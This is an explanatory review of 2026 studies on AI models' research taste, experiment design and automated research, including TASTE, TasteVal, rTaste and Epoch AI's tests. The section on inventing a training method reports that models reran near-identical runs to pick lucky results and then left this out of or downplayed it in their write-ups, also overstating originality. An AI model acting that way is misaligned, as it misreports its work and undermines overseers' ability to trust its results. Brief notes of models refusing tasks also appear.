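In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on proposals for AI safety research, a field where many questions have no clear measure of success. They looked for comparisons on which experienced researchers would agree. The work was part of Anthropic's Fellows Program.

The study started with 93 proposals that people had written for the programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them and wrote new proposals to answer those questions. This produced 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. Four researchers worked on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

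Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. For judgments made with strong confidence after a discussion, researchers agreed 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

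The confident researcher's preference counts as the right answer. To estimate how well other people would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the confident researcher. The proposal with the higher score was the right one 77% of the time, and 83% of the time for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

The models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed, the best would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is somewhat better evidence that it has real ability. It improved by the same amount, from 46% to 58%, when it scored each proposal separately.

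Some of the models' errors come from misreading the task. The instructions told researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. This and its overall score imply that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs with the same question, which is worse than guessing. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

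The selection also leaves out most of the difficult choices. A researcher deciding between two promising projects may well score them one point apart, and *TASTE* excludes such pairs. In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. Settling these questions takes research taste. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix.

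Nobody carried out the projects, so the 77% measures agreement between colleagues. Their accuracy at predicting which project would succeed may be higher or lower. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with someone, while each model worked alone. The results show only that the models did worse than these researchers did after a discussion, on cases where at least one researcher was sure.

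### Citation speed

*TastyBench* used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, instead of experts. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. A model reduced each abstract to its core idea and left out the results. Other models then repeatedly chose between two of the ideas, and their choices produced a ranking to compare with the citation ranking.

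Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally ineffective, whether they were asked which project to pursue or which paper had gained citations faster. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the full introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one.

Mahajan and colleagues, who built the test, call citation velocity a flawed measure and say it is "dicey" to conclude that models have worse taste than people. They chose citation velocity because it favours techniques that many other researchers can use quickly. That also makes it a poor measure of work that is slow to catch on.

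### Training on citations and journals

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations. They used 720,341 pairs, and the papers in each pair came from the same field and period but had clearly different citation counts. Training raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, and the 1.1-point difference between it and the trained Qwen3 model could easily be due to chance.

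Some of the other gains are less impressive than they look. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if the model picked the right paper both times. A model that always picks the first paper therefore scores zero, while one that chooses a paper at random and sticks with it in both orders scores 50%. The smallest model improved from 5.3% to 61.9%, and much of that must have come from learning to ignore the order.

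These scores are far higher than any in *TastyBench*, probably because the task was easier. *TastyBench* compared papers from one narrow area with their results removed, whereas Tong and colleagues used titles and full abstracts, which usually include the findings. Their test therefore measures how well a model predicts the reception of finished work, which is easier than judging a proposal.

Gong and colleagues came closer to testing models on proposals. They reduced articles from eight social sciences to short pitches containing the research question and theoretical framing, without the methods or results. Models had to predict which of four prestige tiers the article's journal belonged to, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. After training on thousands of pitches from a single field, the best model for each field was right between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology)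 of the time.

In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members judged the same pitches. When their vote wasn't tied, the majority was right on 41.6% of the pitches. The best trained model scored 59.2%, and 11 leading models without the training averaged 31.1%.

These figures exaggerate the difference in taste, because the judges also had to guess where the boundaries between tiers lay. Six of the 11 untrained models never put a pitch in the bottom tier. When models only had to pick which of two management pitches had ended up in the better journal, untrained GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, and training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.0% to 84.3%. So the untrained models could often compare two pitches correctly but were bad at sorting pitches into four equal groups. Similarly, the editors agreed moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on the tiers.

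### Merit or fashion

It is hard to tell whether this training teaches models to recognize good work or fashionable work, because both attract citations. Tong and colleagues found gains of 8 to 12 percentage points even among papers on similar topics or linked to the same researcher, so the models learned more than a list of popular subjects and famous names. The training also helped them predict scores from conference reviewers, who usually judge a paper before it has many citations. But it helped them predict online attention too, which is closer to a measure of popularity.

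Gong and colleagues trained one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles, so some of what it had learned was still useful years later. It also placed too many pitches in the top tier. The researchers attribute this to rising standards at the journals, though changes in topic or style might have contributed.

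The wording of the pitches also affected the results. When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches to short statements of the idea, a trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. They warn that such models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

A better test would use papers that a field ignored at first and valued later. Neither study included such a test, though Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citation counts can miss these papers in their early years.

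Predicting what a field will do next has the same problem. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to a certain date and compared the models' ideas with later papers. Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1 but also made broader predictions, which are more likely to come true. Even a precise prediction that came true wouldn't show that the later papers were worth writing. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) add that this kind of scoring rewards a model for finding the one path that researchers happened to take.

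Tong and colleagues also used a trained judge to teach a model to propose ideas. The model wrote several follow-ups to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Nobody carried out the ideas, but a panel of three other models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when an untrained judge supplied the rewards, so most of the improvement didn't depend on learning from citations.

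### When people carried out the ideas

Chenglei Si and colleagues have tested what happens when people carry out such ideas. In their 2024 study, 49 researchers wrote ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from the model, rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* by randomly assigning ideas from that study to other researchers, who completed 43 projects, 24 based on the model's ideas and 19 on people's. Each project took about 100 hours and ended in a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas.

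| | People's ideas, on paper | People's ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, on paper | Model's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also had lower final scores on all four, but these differences were not statistically significant when each idea's scores were averaged into one. The study therefore shows that the model's early lead disappeared, but it does not settle whether the model's ideas were worse than people's.

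When reviewers saw only the proposals, they often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Once there were results, reviewers noticed poor performance, high computing costs and missing comparisons with other methods. Six of the model's ideas had also called for large studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

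These results cast doubt on the reviewers' judgment as well as the model's ideas. Reviewers' scores for the proposals mostly predicted the scores after the research was done only weakly, and the model's ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to end up less exciting than the others. A model judge trained to match experts' first impressions would learn the same mistakes.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment at this scale with a current model. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which compared AI and human papers in a different field, economics, suggests that ideas were still a weakness of AI in early 2026. It found a gap of 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and 0.90 in execution.

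### Predicting which method will work

Models can do better if they are trained on past results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of AI methods that a published paper had compared, and asked models to predict which had won on more of the tests. GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 such pairs and given a tool for searching older papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without training, leading models of the time did no better than chance, even with the search tool.

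The researchers also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 harder pairs, with five experts for each. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). This lead is encouraging but too small to show how much better the system is. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of the losing methods didn't mislead the system, which suggests it wasn't relying on prestige.

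Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 ideas that researchers had carried out but not published, and it was right 63.6% of the time. Later, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained smaller models on public leaderboards, and *rTaste* (2026) had agents forecast the results of experiments they proposed themselves.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used this kind of judgment to guide an AI agent as it worked. The agent worked on a machine-learning task by writing a program, running it and then modifying the best program so far. Writing a new version is quick, but running it can take hours. At each step the agent therefore wrote 15 candidates and ran only the winner of a knockout tournament, in which a preference model compared them two at a time. The preference model had access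 to earlier programs and their scores.

In a second version, the preference model could also run pilot experiments of up to five minutes before most of its choices, such as training on part of the data. In both versions, the language model Qwen3.6-27B wrote the candidates and chose between them. The agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 tasks, and the researchers repeated every task ten times. A score of 0 matches the worst result by any agent, and 1 matches the best published result.

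| How the agent chose what to run | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Preference model without experiments | 0.711 |
| Preference model with pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running every candidate and keeping the best, with the extra time not counted | 0.748 |

The preference model without experiments closed about 42% of the gap between choosing at random and running everything, and the one with pilots closed about 70%. Both matched random choice's 24-hour result in only around 15 hours. But the improvement wasn't consistent, since a run with either preference model had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one, and the confidence intervals only just excluded 50%. As in *TasteVal*, people had chosen the problems, so the results are about experimental taste.

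Pilot experiments made a larger difference when Foster and colleagues tested the judgments separately, on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs. The models had to predict which program in each pair would lead to the better result after further changes. Without experiments, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right between 65% and 67% of the time, and combining their reasoning raised this to 69%. GPT-5 reached 79% with five minutes of experiments, but only 84% with four hours. Pilots were more reliable when they used all the data rather than a sample, and less reliable when they left out training techniques that the full program needed to work well.

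## What happens when AI designs the experiments or picks the research idea

Besides picking the better of two proposals, a researcher has to come up with experiments, run them and decide what to do after a disappointing result. Several studies from the second half of 2026 gave this work to AI systems. The best models matched or beat experts at designing experiments for a fixed problem, but did poorly when they had to invent a method or produce a whole paper. The studies are hard to compare because they differ in more than the task.

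### Experiments for a fixed problem

*TasteVal*, from October 2026, separates the choice of experiments from the programming. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. An AI agent called the Coder writes the program, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher can't do better just by writing better code. One monitoring model rejects descriptions that would leave research decisions to the Coder, and another rejects reports in which the Coder interprets results or suggests next steps.

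Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. They keep the tasks secret but published an unused example. In it, the Researcher has about five billion tokens (short pieces of text) of raw web pages in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small language model. The score measures how well that model predicts good text, weighting every language equally. The pool has about 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language the same share would mean repeating the Zulu pages more than four times, including the spam. The Researcher has to decide whether that is better than filtering the Zulu pages and using the space for something else, and which experiment to run to find out.

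Each run has a budget of 40 GPU hours and 120 hours of elapsed time. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts used the same Coder and budgets, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline. Twenty models released between 2023 and 2026 made six attempts at each task.

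The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the GPU time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach it. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn use the lower of the two final scores and count the whole budget of the run that ended there. Suppose each run has a budget of 40 hours, a weak starting solution scores 0, and the expert's final result scores 1. If a model reaches 1 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5, its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If another model ends at 0.6, and the expert passed 0.6 after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

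The compute multiplier doesn't measure how far a model gets beyond the expert. A second measure, the performance multiplier, depends only on the final score, not on speed, so it would be 1.5 and 0.6 for these two models. The table gives both measures, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) | 24 |
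| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) | 25 |
| Best human expert | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.37) | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31 to 1.09) | 0.92 (0.71 to 1.15) | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 (0.39 to 0.98) | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.55) | 85 |

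On the best estimate, Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' GPU time. It cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The intervals are wide mostly because there are only eight tasks and results vary greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one task, but excluding that task for everyone barely changes its multiplier.

Its final results were only modestly better than the experts'. The two figures are compatible because progress slows late in a run. If each doubling of GPU time adds only 0.1 to the score at that stage, a model that is 0.1 ahead of the expert has a compute multiplier of about 2.

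The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The three-month figure therefore reflects how quickly models are learning to reach a given result with less computing, while the quality of their final results is improving much more slowly. One possible reason for the difference is that models have reached the part of the curve where a small gain in score is worth many hours of computing.

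### How the models and experts worked

The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. In the strongest human runs among the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to combine several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea halfway, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

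A good researcher can also save compute by predicting a result without running the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models could do this on 1,173 experiments from the main runs, giving each model a description of the experiment and the scores of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from assuming the score would match the previous one and the smallest error that random variation allows.

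Extra thinking may help too. When the researchers stopped Opus 5.0 from sitting idle while experiments ran, it began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the uncertainty interval includes zero improvement.

Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their tasks may overstate the models' ability. Every task fits on one GPU and can be scored quickly with little random error, while frontier AI research uses far more computing and often has no clean measure of progress. But they did little to tune the models' set-up, and spending as much on a model as on an expert might improve its results considerably.

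### Experiments inspired by a new paper

In *rTaste*, also from October 2026, models had to choose the question as well as the experiment. Six models each received seven papers on language processing, between about two weeks and two months old, along with their code. Each model worked on each paper once alone and once as a team of several copies, and each time proposed five small experiments meant to show whether a direction deserved a larger study. This produced 415 experiments instead of 420 because one provider's model refused a request.

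Each proposal included a test that the experiment could pass or fail, such as one method beating another by at least 5 percentage points. The proposing model estimated the chance of passing and ranked its five experiments. Other model instances then tried to run every experiment, with a limit of 45 minutes on one GPU, and completed 412.

Three model auditors decided whether each experiment was sound and rated its research value, and two models searched for similar earlier work. They judged 194 of the 415 experiments (47%) to be sound, valuable and new. Being new was a weak requirement, because the papers were so recent that hardly anyone had had time to follow them up. Many of the new experiments also appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written after reading only the paper.

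Under a stricter standard, at least two of three model reviewers had to judge that an experiment went beyond the paper and that few or none of ten researchers would think of it. Of the 194 experiments that were sound, valuable and new, 73 met this standard, or 18% of all the proposals. The standard was met by 126 proposals overall, so 58% of those were also sound, valuable and new, compared with 42% of the other 289. The more original ideas weren't worse on average, though two strong models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, had proposed two-thirds of them.

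The models' rankings were of limited use. In 38% of cases, a model's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written first worked almost as well, and the 3-percentage-point difference could easily be chance. Models tended to write their most obvious experiment first and then rank it first. They also favoured experiments that were likely to pass. The top-ranked experiment passed its test 47% of the time, compared with 29% for the lowest-ranked.

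Their forecasts were somewhat better. *rTaste* uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.49 if it fails. The models averaged 0.192, while using the pass rate from the other papers as the forecast gave 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had read only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well as the model that had designed them, so searching the literature and planning the experiments gave the designer no measurable advantage in predicting the results.

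Whether an experiment passes is also a poor measure of its quality, because the model that proposes it sets the threshold. On one paper, models proposed essentially the same experiment four times, and the reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three of the proposals required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set strict tests, so 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

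No person judged any of these experiments. Two of the three auditors were models that had also proposed and run experiments, and the auditors rated research value after seeing the results. Model judges readily approve weak ideas, so experts might well accept fewer than 194. The ranking results may understate what models can do, since the models knew that every experiment would run and had little reason to rank carefully.

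### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. The agents had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model, implement it and show that it beat a strong existing method. The standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU hours, 75 times the *TasteVal* budget, and no internet access.

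Neither Sol's technique nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's achieved 35% of it, but it also made training much slower. It achieved only 15% when compared after similar amounts of time and without the parts that broke the rules. The technique also seems to be copied from methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

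Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the true mean. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned the practice only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left it out. Both write-ups also made the techniques sound more original than they were. A person would have to check such work closely before relying on it, which reduces the benefit of delegating it.

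The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and both seemed to recall its details. Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO but did not match the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several experiments gave negative results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them. The test covers only one invention, so it's a poor basis for estimating how often models could match human methods.

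### Whole research projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two finished but unpublished papers. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, additional money for GPUs and full access to the internet. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

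The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. Poor engineering was not the reason, as the agents repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and completed large literature reviews. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and both reviewers noticed a resemblance to their own early ideas.

The agents had trouble testing those hypotheses. They used small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped an idea after a weak result. In the project on personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the project on tables, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for didn't work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the step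 from a few failed attempts to this conclusion "a huge leap". The agents also started with their most ambitious ideas, so giving up too early left them with the least interesting ones.

The agents could request reviews from another AI agent, but the criticism didn't get them back on track. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. Its reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made, mixed in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

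These agents were fairly honest about their failures, unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because they had no single score to raise by rerunning experiments.

The researchers repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent did better by using real data in which the shift had occurred naturally, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and again made no new contribution.

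These results warrant caution because they cover only two questions. The reviewers had already answered both in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. Still, the reviewers' main complaints were about the choice of data and the reasoning, and some of the agents' own AI reviewers made the same complaints.

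Epoch AI has also tested models on the kind of work its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria on average.

Mantell and Stewart report that the October answer to whether AI could do the staff's jobs was "not yet". The tasks require models to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it sets for people. The average also covers work such as graphic design, so it is only weak evidence about research taste. In November, Epoch AI extended the testing to newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which covers the two models in the title and four others.

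### Staying close to existing ideas

Models seldom moved far from published work, whatever the task. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the final *TasteVal* solutions into four levels of originality: following a known recipe, combining known components, changing a known component, or containing something absent from the literature. None of the 540 reached the last level, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

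But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed a known component. Combining existing methods may be the best way to do well on such tasks in 40 GPU hours, so the absence of inventions doesn't show that models lack an ability the experts have.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, found the same pattern when it had agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. Agents in an earlier version had struggled to find new ideas, possibly because they paid too much attention to other people's attempts, so the company cut off their internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked all resembled published ones.

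In *rTaste*, where the models could ask any question, 66% of the experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. Independent attempts also converged. One paper described a faster way for a model to generate text and argued in an appendix that the method was correct. The four larger models each worked on that paper alone and as a team, and all eight sets of proposals began with the same check of that argument. *rTaste* cites work by Yixuan Tang and Yi Yang, who found that agents' ideas tend to stay close to the literature they start from.

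Such convergence is a problem if a laboratory hopes to explore more widely by running many agents, because eight copies of one experiment produce far less information than eight different ones. It is less of a problem for checking new papers, where the obvious check is often worth doing. *rTaste* had no human comparison, so its figures do not show whether people given the same papers would have varied more in their choices.

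### Whether more freedom means worse results

The results seem to get worse as people decide less in advance.

| Study | What people supplied | What judged the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | Problem, data and scoring method | Automatic score, compared with experts | Best model needed less than half the experts' GPU time |
| *rTaste* | A recent paper and its code | Other models | 47% of experiments sound, valuable and new |
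| Owen and Bye | Goal, starting method and scoring method | Automatic score, compared with a published technique | 15% of the technique's gain for one model, none for the other |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Research question | Authors of the original papers | Both papers rejected |

These studies are hard to rank on a single scale. The models in *rTaste* chose their own questions but ran only small experiments, while the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues received a question and had to do everything else. The standards the AI's work was compared against differ even more. An expert with 40 GPU hours is much easier to beat than a published technique or a conference paper that took months. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days to answer the two questions, and they might not have produced acceptable papers either.

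Opus 4.8 took part in two of the studies, which allows a more direct comparison. On *TasteVal* it came close to the best experts, with a compute multiplier of 0.84. In the other study, both of its papers were rejected, and each needed a few more weeks or months of human work to meet the standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of that difference by making versions of four tasks in which the Researcher could not see the scoring method, the validation data or any scores. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden scores poorly.

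This is the cleanest evidence that models do worse with less guidance, because the problem and the budget stayed the same, but it is still weak. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could also see their scores, so the lower multipliers don't show how the models would compare with people working without scores.

More good ideas would not necessarily prevent the failures in the more open-ended studies. The agents that wrote the rejected papers began with hypotheses that experts found reasonable, but dropped them after weak tests. Fable 5.1 started to implement a technique already known to work, but dropped it after several negative results. In both cases, the agent had an idea worth pursuing but misinterpreted the failed experiments, which is a failure of experimental taste.

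## What a low hit rate implies for autonomous research

Many success rates for AI research are low. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of the problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and Google DeepMind's agent found new solutions to 0.6% of the 700 Erdős problems it tried. Whether such systems can do research alone depends on who or what has to find the good results. A system that fails 98 times in 100 can still work alone if a program can discard the failures using little compute, but people have to stay involved if only an expert or a laboratory can identify them.

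### The cost of an accepted result

Suppose each claim costs g to generate, a share q of the claims goes to a human reviewer, and each review costs r. If a share p of all the claims is accepted in the end, then N claims cost N(g + qr) in total and produce pN accepted results. The average cost of an accepted result is therefore

(g + qr) / p

In OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of the conjectures with a budget of up to $50 per conjecture. Each settled conjecture therefore cost at most about $167 on average, counting failed attempts. At a 3% rate, the cost would be at most about $1,667, but nobody would have to read the failures because Lean checks the proofs.

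Each accepted result costs much more when people do the checking. Suppose a claim costs $1 to generate, a fifth of the claims go to a reviewer who charges $200 per claim, and 2% of all the claims are good. Each accepted result then costs (1 + 0.2 × 200) / 0.02, or $2,050. Of that, $50 pays for generating 50 claims and $2,000 pays for reviewing ten of them. The table shows the cost under different conditions.

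| Conditions | Reviews per 1,000 claims | Accepted results | Reviews per accepted result | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 200 | 20 | 10 | $2,050 |
| Generating claims is free | 200 | 20 | 10 | $2,000 |
| A filter passes only the good claims | 20 | 20 | 1 | $250 |
| A filter passes only good claims but loses half of them | 10 | 10 | 1 | $300 |
| Each review is a $20,000 laboratory test | 200 | 20 | 10 | $200,050 |

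A good filter cuts the resources needed by almost 90%, while making generation more efficient hardly helps. A filter is worth having even if it discards half the good claims, because replacing them takes few resources. The main danger is that it may discard the most original ones.

The number of reviews per accepted result, q/p, is therefore a better guide to autonomy than the hit rate. In Google DeepMind's experiment, mathematicians graded 212 responses and found four new solutions, or one for every 53 responses. OpenConjecture's answers cost about a dollar per attempt, but no expert has reviewed them, so nobody knows what an accepted one costs.

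The $167 figure also covers only settling a conjecture that a person had already posed. If a system chose its own claims, Lean could confirm which ones it had proved but not which were worth proving. Suppose each proved claim costs $167, an expert charges $200 to judge whether it is interesting, and 5% of the proved claims are interesting. Each interesting one then costs about $7,300, and the expert has to read 20 proved claims on average to find it.

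### Systems that know which of their results are good

Two systems could each produce 1,000 claims, 20 of them good, and so have the same hit rate of 2%. If one hands over only the 20 good claims and the other leaves people to search through all 1,000, only the first could work mostly alone.

Current systems can pick out their best work when a program scores it, but the evidence is weaker where no such program exists. In *rTaste*, choosing an experiment by a model's own ranking was hardly better than taking the one it had written first. Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* says language models solved between six and eight of the first ten First Proof questions, though there was no official grading. It also quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said the good solutions sat among "an enormous amount of garbage". So even though the models solved most of the questions, people still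 had to find the good solutions.

People don't have to review every result indefinitely, though. If they check 300 randomly chosen results from a system and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its results are wrong. They could then let it produce thousands more and check only an occasional sample. This works only while the system stays with the same kind of problem, which is a serious limit for research that is supposed to explore new ones.

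### When the check is an experiment

Outside mathematics and computing, checking a claim often means doing an experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedical experiments with mathematics and program search, where a system can check a candidate almost as soon as it has generated it, at negligible cost. Generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result only partly settles the question. Zitnik proposes that AI keep reviewing hypotheses as results come in, while scientists choose which experiments to run.

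Time can be a tighter limit than money. Suppose a laboratory can run 50 tests a year and one in ten of the hypotheses it tests is good. It will get about five good results a year whether an AI system gives it 50 hypotheses or 50,000, unless someone gets better at choosing which to test.

Robots can relieve only some of this pressure so far. James Zou, a Stanford biomedical data scientist who has built AI-run virtual laboratories, told Scientific American that the experiments people can automate are mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Hall also reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

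There is some evidence that untested ideas are already piling up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection.

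Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is 1 hour 45 minutes.

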